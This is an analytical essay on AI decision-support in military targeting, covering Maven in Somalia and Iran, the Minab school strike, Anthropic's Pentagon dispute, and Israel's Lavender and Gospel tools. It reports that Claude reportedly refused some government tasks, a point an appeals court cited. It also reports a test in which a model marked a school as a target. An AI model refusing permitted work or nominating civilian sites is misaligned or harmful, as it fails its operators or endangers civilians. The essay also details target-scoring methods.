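| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Airwars and the Intercept published the investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The headline is accurate, but most of the rise came from an increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

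The increase in deadliness is also statistically weak, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. If four more of the earlier strikes had harmed a civilian, the rates in the two periods would have been about the same.

Maven could still have caused the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, but the rules for strikes had changed first. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Under Barack Obama, the military could usually target members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they threatened the United States. The new order let the military kill anyone it judged to be a member, with less consultation between agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive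 US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Officers further down the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The timing makes this a strong rival explanation. Amnesty International's report *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 American strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than from 2012 to 2016 combined. Nearly all of that increase came before Maven arrived. Officials at US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, gave another explanation for the continued rise, saying that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019).

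It would be fairer to leave out the months before March 2017 and compare the next nine months, which had the new rules but not Maven, with the later period, which had both. But that comparison would include very few strikes, and it couldn't separate Maven's effect from that of the improvement in Somali forces. A list of the strikes in which Maven found the target would help much more, but only the Pentagon could supply one.

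The investigation does not include a response from the Pentagon. Palantir told its reporters that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. This reply was general and did not dispute the numbers. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says the secrecy makes AI's role "nigh impossible" to establish. He concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the same lack of records makes it impossible to show that Maven increased harm.

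Some of what Manson learned about Somalia is troubling however one interprets the numbers. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the risks of getting things wrong there "weren't as high", presumably meaning the risks to the military. But engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the very low accuracy reported for unfamiliar terrain may not apply there.

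### Counting targets in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and writers have since quoted many large numbers about Maven's role, often without saying what the numbers measure. Manson's figures are for capacity, and she says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 with them. Processing a target presumably means taking it through some of the steps before approval, though it is unclear how many.

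The military struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report that Lindsay cites. Newsmax reports an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

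| Targets | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 a day | processing capacity before language models | Manson |
| 5,000 a day | processing capacity with them | Manson |
| about 1,000 on day one | suggestions from Claude in Maven | The Decoder |
| about 1,000 on day one | targets struck | Washington Post |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | targets struck | Center for Strategic and International Studies |

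The two first-day figures do not establish that the military struck whatever Claude suggested, because no public record shows that the two sets of targets were the same, and one figure may be a garbled version of the other. Nor do the figures of 500 and 5,000 show that people rejected nine targets out of ten. The system could process 5,000 targets, but nobody has published how many it did process on any day of the war, or how many of those an officer rejected.

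If the full capacity of 5,000 targets a day were used, one person working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each target. With twenty people on duty at all times, each target would get just under six minutes. Manson reported in 2024 that one targeter could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

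It is also unclear how much of the tempo in Iran was due to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Air forces usually prepare their opening targets long before a war, and the United States had been collecting intelligence on Iranian bases for decades. The later pace may be better evidence of what the software added, because staff then had to find new targets and check old ones during the war.

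### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit one of the targets, the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that 123 children were killed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported more than 150 deaths in total, and Iran has said that 168 children died.

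The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a wall separated the school from the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes a 2018 picture that shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had its own website.

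At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility in 2026. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial picture from 2018, so either the pictures were older than reported or nobody looked at them closely.

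More than two dozen current and former officials described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. They blamed the old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the administration's order for an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. They also said some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, and on Maven in particular, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

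Many people imagine a different failure, in which a program misidentifies a school as a barracks. No published evidence shows that Maven or Claude picked out the building, or that either fired without human approval. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The full findings, which might answer that question, remain secret.

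Semafor's sources said in March that people, not AI, were to blame. Their account and Bloomberg's are more compatible than the headlines suggest. In both, people failed to correct a record, and reviewers who saw only that record had little reason to doubt it. Officials also told Bloomberg that some reviewers expected the software to catch such errors. If Maven took its description of the site from the main database, it had no separate source to check that description against.

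A staff without Maven could have made the same mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's new address. Slower work might not have saved the school, but it might have forced the staff to prepare fewer targets or given someone time to order a new picture. If Maven contributed, it probably did so by letting the staff prepare so many targets so quickly and by giving them false confidence that something was checking the targets.

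Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to a source quoted by Bloomberg, the company later built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies a human reviewer might have missed. Some staff had apparently expected such a check, but Maven seems not to have had it in that form in February.

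Such checks would also need testing. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, gave several models real satellite images of the Minab school in a simulated search for targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of ordinary trials, according to *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian report by Channel 24. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test is not evidence about the strike itself, because it used commercial models rather than military versions, and Opus 5.5 was released months after the strike. But it does suggest that checking images with a language model is not yet a dependable safeguard.

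In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The UN-backed mission has since found, in a non-binding report, reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued from the first leaked findings that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The people who plan and approve an attack bear that legal duty, whatever software they use.

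### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and by early 2026 the two were arguing over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

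Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that current models are not capable of making life-and-death decisions without a person. The Pentagon says it may use the technology for any lawful military purpose. The two positions conflict wherever the law allows something that Anthropic would refuse. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons restricts them but does not ban them, so the Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still build a weapon that Anthropic's limit would exclude. Channel 24 reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has found that the Pentagon does not currently use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons. This part of the dispute therefore concerned future uses.

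In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to remove the limits. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. That label, which it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, let it bar contractors from using Claude in military work. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

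The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

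The appeals court focused more on who controls the model than on the merits of either limit. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved these problems. Some of this reasoning could apply to almost any model supplier, since suppliers generally train their own models and send updates.

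On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the court had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. Two days later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". By then Anthropic had no current Pentagon contract, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI did.

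Michael also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic has described, and they seem inconsistent with the reports of Claude sorting targets for Maven. He may have been referring to the company's general terms of service rather than the terms it offered the military. The difference matters because a ban on battlefield management would cover much of decision support, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not restrict at all.

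Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a limit of the second kind misses the main danger because its central safeguard is a person who authorises each attack. In her view, people can still judge whether a target is lawful when software only displays information. Once the software generates the target itself, the person who approves it no longer has the context needed for a legal judgement. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the related point that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

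The Minab strike supports the first part of Villar's argument. By Cooper's account, people decided what to attack, so the military could have respected both of Anthropic's limits and still hit the school. The strike is no reason to drop the limit on autonomous weapons, which would preserve a human step that could catch some errors. But Villar goes too far when she claims that recommended targets prevent users from understanding the context. An officer who receives a recommendation can still ask for a recent photograph, which at Minab would have shown a playground. She also describes the growing use of decision support as an attempt to make controversial weapons look legitimate. That is hard to reconcile with the Navy's use of such systems in the 1980s, long before governments began negotiating over autonomous weapons.

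Her distinction between displaying information and generating targets could still serve as a contractual limit. A supplier might let customers use its model to summarise reports and answer questions about a site, but not to nominate or rank targets. The two uses are hard to separate in Maven, because an officer could ask for a summary of the ten most threatening sites and receive a target list. The Pentagon would also be unlikely to accept such a limit, given that Michael cites a ban on battlefield management as a reason to call Anthropic a risk.

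## Whether human approval is a real decision

A contract that includes Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would require a person to approve a recommended strike, but that person might still be unable to refuse. An officer with full authority to refuse may not have the twenty minutes he needs to find out that he should. He may see only the evidence in favour of an attack, or expect trouble from his superiors if he slows the work down. Although no weapon fires without his approval, it is a formality if nothing he could have learned in the time available would have led him to refuse.

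Such an officer lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which requires that people have the information, time and power to determine the use of force, not just give formal consent. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase in 2013, but governments have never agreed on what would satisfy it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the best-known attempt to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

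Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to hit supply trucks and spare ambulances. The system meets this condition if it spares an ambulance because either the software or a reviewer recognises it as one. But the software might score vehicles only by their routes, and the reviewer might see only a score on a map. The reviewer would then approve a strike on an ambulance that makes the same trips as a supply truck, and the commander's wish to spare ambulances would have no effect.

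Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. This condition can also fail even though someone clicks to approve. The reviewer may have heard only that the software is very accurate. An engineer may know that it confuses ambulances with trucks in cities, but not that the army has started using it in one. The commander who moved it there may never have heard of the problem.

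Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so an automatic weapon could in principle satisfy both. But human approval is what separates decision-support software from an autonomous weapon, so it matters whether the person approving can tell good recommendations from bad ones and reject the bad ones.

The approval rate alone doesn't settle this. An officer who approves 98 recommendations out of 100 may be a rubber stamp, or may have caught the only two mistakes. A better measure is

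D = P(approves, if the recommendation is right) − P(approves, if it is wrong)

Someone who approves everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who refuses everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. The officer who caught both mistakes scores 1. Too much trust and too little get the same score because neither officer is judging the recommendations. An armed force could estimate this score by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to the queue, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Armies may do this with their target lists, but none has published the results.

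### The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Most of the public evidence about hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the Israeli military's software, including three tools that help choose targets, using official statements, press reports, interviews, and data the military had apparently put online by mistake. Details of who approves what come mainly from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and another Israeli news outlet, and from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that Slashdot quotes.

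| Tool | What it produces | Reported human step |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | lists of buildings and other structures to attack | an analyst vets each one, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank |
| Lavender | a score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant | officers set the cut-off score, and an officer checks each name |
| Where's Daddy | an alert when a listed person enters a place, often the family home | an officer marks the house for bombing |

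None of the three can launch anything, so all are decision-support systems.

Lavender resembles SKYNET, the American program that looked for couriers' phones in Pakistan. Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program a list of known militants and data on a much larger population whose status is unrecorded. Some people in the larger group may be undiscovered militants, so the program can't treat them all as innocent. It looks for characteristics that are common among the known militants and raises the score of anyone who shares them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, suggests examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phone or address. People who flee their homes in a war may well change phones and addresses often too.

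+972 Magazine's account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used such tools during the war. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to check from the voice that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human". If the target passed this check, the army could bomb him at home, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die with him.

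The 10 per cent error rate is less reliable than it looks. If the sample had 400 names, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent. More importantly, the rate depends on the cut-off score. B. said that on days when targets ran short, his unit attacked people with lower scores, and that at times the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Checking several hundred names can't establish the error rate at a cut-off that officers chose later. The rate also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

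The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It says that analysts must verify every target independently, and that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. It also denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to try to predict whether someone is one.

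That last denial is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch reports that in February 2023, months before the war, the head of data science at Unit 8200 lectured on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. The denial could be accurate if the military had stopped using the tool, or if it doesn't consider a score a prediction, but it hasn't said which.

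The officers' account has weaknesses too. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army approved Lavender's lists at about the time this bombing would have ended. A footnote in a 2026 study of American cadets, discussed below, calls the reports of reviews lasting only seconds probably incorrect and cites the Washington Post. But the Post reported that the army weakened its checks when the war started. Officers had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, and now they needed only one. In some cases, according to the Post, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation. Practice may have varied between units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.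 Some reviews were probably as short as B. described, but nobody has shown how many.

Operators may have had less power to refuse targets than to add them. One source told +972 Magazine that he had put about 1,200 names into the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. Nobody described similar pressure to remove names. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The Post reported, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that the Gospel could quickly produce hundreds of additional targets, which helped the campaign continue without interruption.

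The military's stated goal for the Gospel is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes, according to a statement in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*. Agreement can rise because the software improves or because analysts stop disagreeing with it. The goal therefore makes sense only if analysts identify a building before they see the recommendation.

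### How many wrong recommendations get approved

If reviewers never refuse a correct recommendation, the number of wrong approvals depends on three quantities:

W = N × e × (1 − c)

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 20 through. If they catch only 20 per cent, they let 80 through.

Less time for each review should lower c, but by how much is a matter of guesswork. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of catching an error in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/5), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A reviewer then catches 63 per cent of errors in five minutes and 86 per cent in ten. One person working a ten-hour shift would produce these results if 10 per cent of the recommendations were wrong:

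| Time for each | Number reviewed | Wrong ones among them | Share caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 6 | 86% | 0.8 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 60 | 18% | 49 |
| 20 seconds | 1,800 | 180 | 6% | 168 |

Cutting the review time from ten minutes to 20 seconds per case lets a reviewer handle 30 times as many cases but produces about 200 times as many wrong approvals, because the reviewer sees more errors and misses a larger share of them. Thirty people with ten minutes per case could review the same 1,800 recommendations and approve about 24 wrong ones. An army that wants more targets, not its software, therefore decides whether to get them by hiring more reviewers or by giving each one less time per case.

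More time helps only if a reviewer has something useful to look at. According to the officers, reviewers checked Lavender's names by confirming that the target was male. If a phone has passed to a random adult in the family, this check should catch the error about half the time. It catches almost nothing when the program has marked a male police officer, or when a militant has given his phone to his son or brother. B. said that most of the mistakes came from phones passed to a male relative or another man. For this check, c was therefore between zero and a half, and probably close to zero. If all 37,000 names had gone through the check and 10 per cent were wrong, between 1,850 and 3,700 wrong names would have passed. This is not an estimate of deaths, because nobody has published how many of these people the army attacked.

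The change in the rule on human sources also affects how many mistaken names get through. Suppose a human source wrongly supports a mistaken name one time in five, and two sources err independently. A rule requiring two sources would let through 4 of every 100 mistaken names, while a rule requiring one would let through 20. If both sources heard the same rumour, their errors are not independent, and requiring the second source would exclude far fewer mistaken names.

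Refusals can do harm too. A reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of 900 correct recommendations leaves 45 real militants alone, some of whom may go on to kill people. A commander who distrusts the system may also hurt civilians by ignoring a correct warning that a building is full of families.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Psychologists usually study automation bias together with its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards distrust, those with a little knowledge trusted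 it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closer to trusting it the right amount. The survey dates from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, so the size of each group has probably changed considerably since.

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. After five practice pictures, each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The adviser, human or AI, was described as either extensively tested or still in training, but chance determined whether its advice was right. Participants received no advice in a ninth of the trials.

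The main results cover the five easier pictures, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. By both measures, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to the description of the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when told that it had been tested extensively. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

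The study reports almost equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and her co-authors say they selected trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included almost every trial with AI advice, even those in which the two agreed. The 702 members of the public saw 3,510 easier pictures, and the AI advised on about 45 per cent of all pictures, which would give about 1,580 trials with advice. The comparison uses 1,592. Anyone who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as rejecting good advice.

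This matters less for the finding on over-trust. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets therefore probably had more correct answers that bad advice could lead them to change, yet they switched less. But the study can't show whether cadets distrust good advice as much as the public does.

The study also can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were surveyed three years after the public, knew more about AI, and volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. About 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not identified the cause and want similar tests on sergeants and experienced officers.

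Real targeting differs from this task in ways that could raise or lower trust in the machine. The participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas an officer reviewing Lavender's list started from the machine's answer. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine gave no alert. About half the advice in the experiment was wrong, while a working system might be right nine times out of ten. Earlier research cited in the study found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct names in a row is less able to spot the next mistake than a cadet on the tenth picture.

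Nobody in the experiment was exhausted or grieving, had a commander demanding targets, or would kill anyone by making a mistake. Fear of a terrible mistake might make soldiers more careful than students filling in a survey. Anger might make them less careful, and it might also make them prefer the machine. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His doubt about the soldier was reasonable, but people in the same state of mind set Lavender's cut-off scores.

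### Whether such aids can protect civilians

Software could help attackers take the precautions the law requires and judge whether civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It can find a clinic on a map that an officer has overlooked, or compare the damage different bombs would do to the house next door. It can also give staff more time for checking. If a program takes a minute to find a possible target that an analyst would have needed an hour to find, the analyst could spend the other 59 minutes examining it.

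The Israeli military claims this benefit. According to The Jerusalem Post, it told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The military has published nothing that would let others compare strikes with and without the tools. According to RUSI's analysis, AI could improve targeting, but the evidence from Gaza points to a preference for speed over accuracy, so the army seems to have used the 59 minutes on more targets.

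Another Israeli military tool, meant to help officers take precautions for civilians, could mislead them. In October 2023 the military told residents of northern Gaza to leave and tracked their phones to estimate how many had gone. A map divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by the share of residents who had left. Officers told journalists that this information helped determine what the military could do in a block and which weapons it would use. But Israel had cut off the electricity, and bombing had damaged the phone network. Gaza had roughly 45 phone subscriptions for every 100 residents, so 1,000 people still in a block would have about 450 phones. If four in five of those phones had no charge or signal, the military would detect only 90 and estimate that 200 people remained. An officer who used the map to take the precautions required by law would then underestimate the number of people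 in the block by a factor of five.

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, grants that these tools can sometimes help to protect civilians, but fears that they will turn a legal judgement into arithmetic. Her example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit on the number of civilian deaths an officer may accept. American officers were meant to use it to decide when to ask a superior. +972 Magazine quotes a US general as saying that in the campaign against Islamic State, the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. The magazine's sources said that in the first weeks in Gaza, the Israeli army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which turned the limit into a standing permission. The army denies that it made such assessments by category.

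A commander needs an estimate of how many people live in a house to weigh their lives against the military advantage of attacking it. A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths leaves out that advantage. Ten expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a crew about to fire rockets at a city but plainly excessive in an attack on a sleeping foot soldier.

A permissive limit on civilian deaths can also do far more harm than mistaken identities. One officer gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, kills everyone inside, and has the wrong man in ten of them. It kills 900 civilians in the 90 houses where it has the right man and 110 in the other ten, counting the misidentified men. Perfect review of the names would have prevented only the 110 deaths. Dorsey is right to worry about numbers that appear to settle the question,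 but people had set the limit in this case.

### Who is responsible for a hollow approval

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use and however carelessly an officer approved its advice. Individual guilt is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a name and sincerely believed that the man was a militant did not intend to attack a civilian. He may have broken the rule that those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, but that alone doesn't amount to the crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough in a case about the siege of Sarajevo. That standard would make it easier to convict a reviewer who knew that he wasn't really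 checking.

Although the reviewers lacked real control over the outcome, the commanders who designed the procedure had a great deal. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong when it removed the requirement to examine the evidence. By this account, the tracing condition may have been met, because somebody senior understood what the system would do. In a later +972 Magazine article, experts in law and AI warfare similarly attributed the killing to human decisions rather than to machines that had escaped control.

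A commander accused of this could point out in their defence that every method of identifying an enemy produces mistakes, that the law sets no maximum error rate, and that human analysts under the same pressure might have done worse. One intelligence source argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every target, so it has to accept the machine's margin of error.

Human Rights Watch replies, in effect, that the law presumes people to be civilians and that a high score doesn't overturn this presumption. This seems the stronger argument, because the shortage of time was partly the army's own doing. The army still investigated senior commanders individually, so it knew how to verify a target. It ran out of time because it had decided to attack tens of thousands of junior men in their homes. An army that can't verify targets that quickly can attack fewer of them. Lack of time would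 be a more convincing defence for a unit under fire with seconds to respond, since a more thorough check may then be impossible.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that governments have treated decision-support software as harmless because a person makes the final decision. They warn that speed, system errors and the way people think can distort both oversight and accountability. An inquiry that starts with the person who gave the approval may go no further, since that person's name is on it. To examine decisions made higher up, investigators would need to know who set the cut-off score, who decided how long a review should take, and what those people had been told about the error rate.

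## Secrecy and complexity in both kinds of system

Investigators trying to learn who set a cut-off score will often find that the information is classified. Secrecy is one of several features that decision-support systems share with the autonomous machines people fear. These shared features can make it hard to rule out that a system is autonomous, but they are not evidence that it is.

| Feature | Meaning | Is it evidence of autonomy of execution? |
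|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | the people who run a system withhold facts about it | no; it hides human control as well as it hides the lack of it |
| Complexity | many parts affect one another, so nobody can foresee every combined effect | no, though unintended effects become more likely |
| Opacity | users or overseers can't see why the system produced an output | no; the output may still need a person's approval |
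| Speed | little time passes between input and effect | yes, if the effect comes sooner than anyone could have approved it |
| Scale | the system handles many cases or affects many people | sometimes, if its staff could not have approved so many |

Speed is evidence that a system acts without human approval only if the time measured is the time it takes to act. A gun that fires half a second after a missile appears on its radar has fired without anyone approving that shot. Software may list 500 targets in half a second, but somebody must act on the list before it has any effect outside the computer.

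None of the five features is evidence that a machine has an objective of its own. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, General John Hyten, who commanded the American nuclear forces, said in 2019 that he was confident their command-and-control system worked but did not understand why or how. He told Congress that he had never lost contact with the force in 27 months. The network was too complicated for its commander to understand, but it still carried orders given by people.

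### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that people call a program opaque for three reasons. Somebody may be hiding how it works, the people examining it may lack the training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow.

The remedy for concealment is disclosure, either to the public or only to inspectors with security clearance. The KGB's RYAN score may have come from a formula short enough to fit on a page, but the formula is still secret. A few leaked slides about SKYNET were enough for outside statisticians to find fault with its method.

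Disclosure is of little use to a senator who can't read code. She needs training or, better, engineers who work for her rather than for the agency or its supplier.

Neither remedy helps much with a large trained network, because even its builders can't explain its scores. FRESH had little of this problem, since it could print the rules behind its advice. Builders of a network can instead use a simpler model where one performs nearly as well, test the network on cases with known answers, or limit what its output can trigger. Testing is a weaker substitute for an explanation, because it shows how often a model errs under test conditions, which a war may not resemble.

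Mistaking secrecy for complexity can easily lead to the wrong remedy. A supplier may tell an army that its model is too complex to explain when the real obstacle is a trade secret. The army might then pay for years of research into explanations instead of negotiating a different contract.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, calls an opaque model inside a classified institution a "double black box". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by an American army lawyer, cites her book as a guide to governing "inherently opaque algorithms employed in an inherently secretive environment".

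Secrecy and complexity are worse together because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. When a civilian model is opaque, such as one that scores loan applicants, researchers can test it from outside, journalists can look for people it has wronged, and those people can sue. Classification prevents nearly all of this. When an institution is secret, a few overseers with security clearance can read its files and question its staff. This works when the reasons for a decision are in the files or known to someone on the staff, but the reasons for a trained network's output may be in neither place.

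Suppose a member of an intelligence committee asks why an agency put a man on a watch list, and the analyst answers that a model gave him a score of 0.93. Both are cleared to discuss the case, but they don't know why the model scored him so high. A university researcher might find out by testing the model, but isn't allowed access to it.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system better known as Dead Hand, is a good test of how secrecy affects beliefs about a machine. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, made it widely known. Bruce Blair, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, had interviewed people who designed and operated it. He described a "doomsday machine" that could launch thousands of warheads after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. By his account it worked like this:

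1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker, which switches the system on.
2. Equipment there checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in contact with the General Staff.
3. If it finds both, the bunker transmits a launch order to special rockets.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and radio the order to the missiles, which can fire without their own crews.

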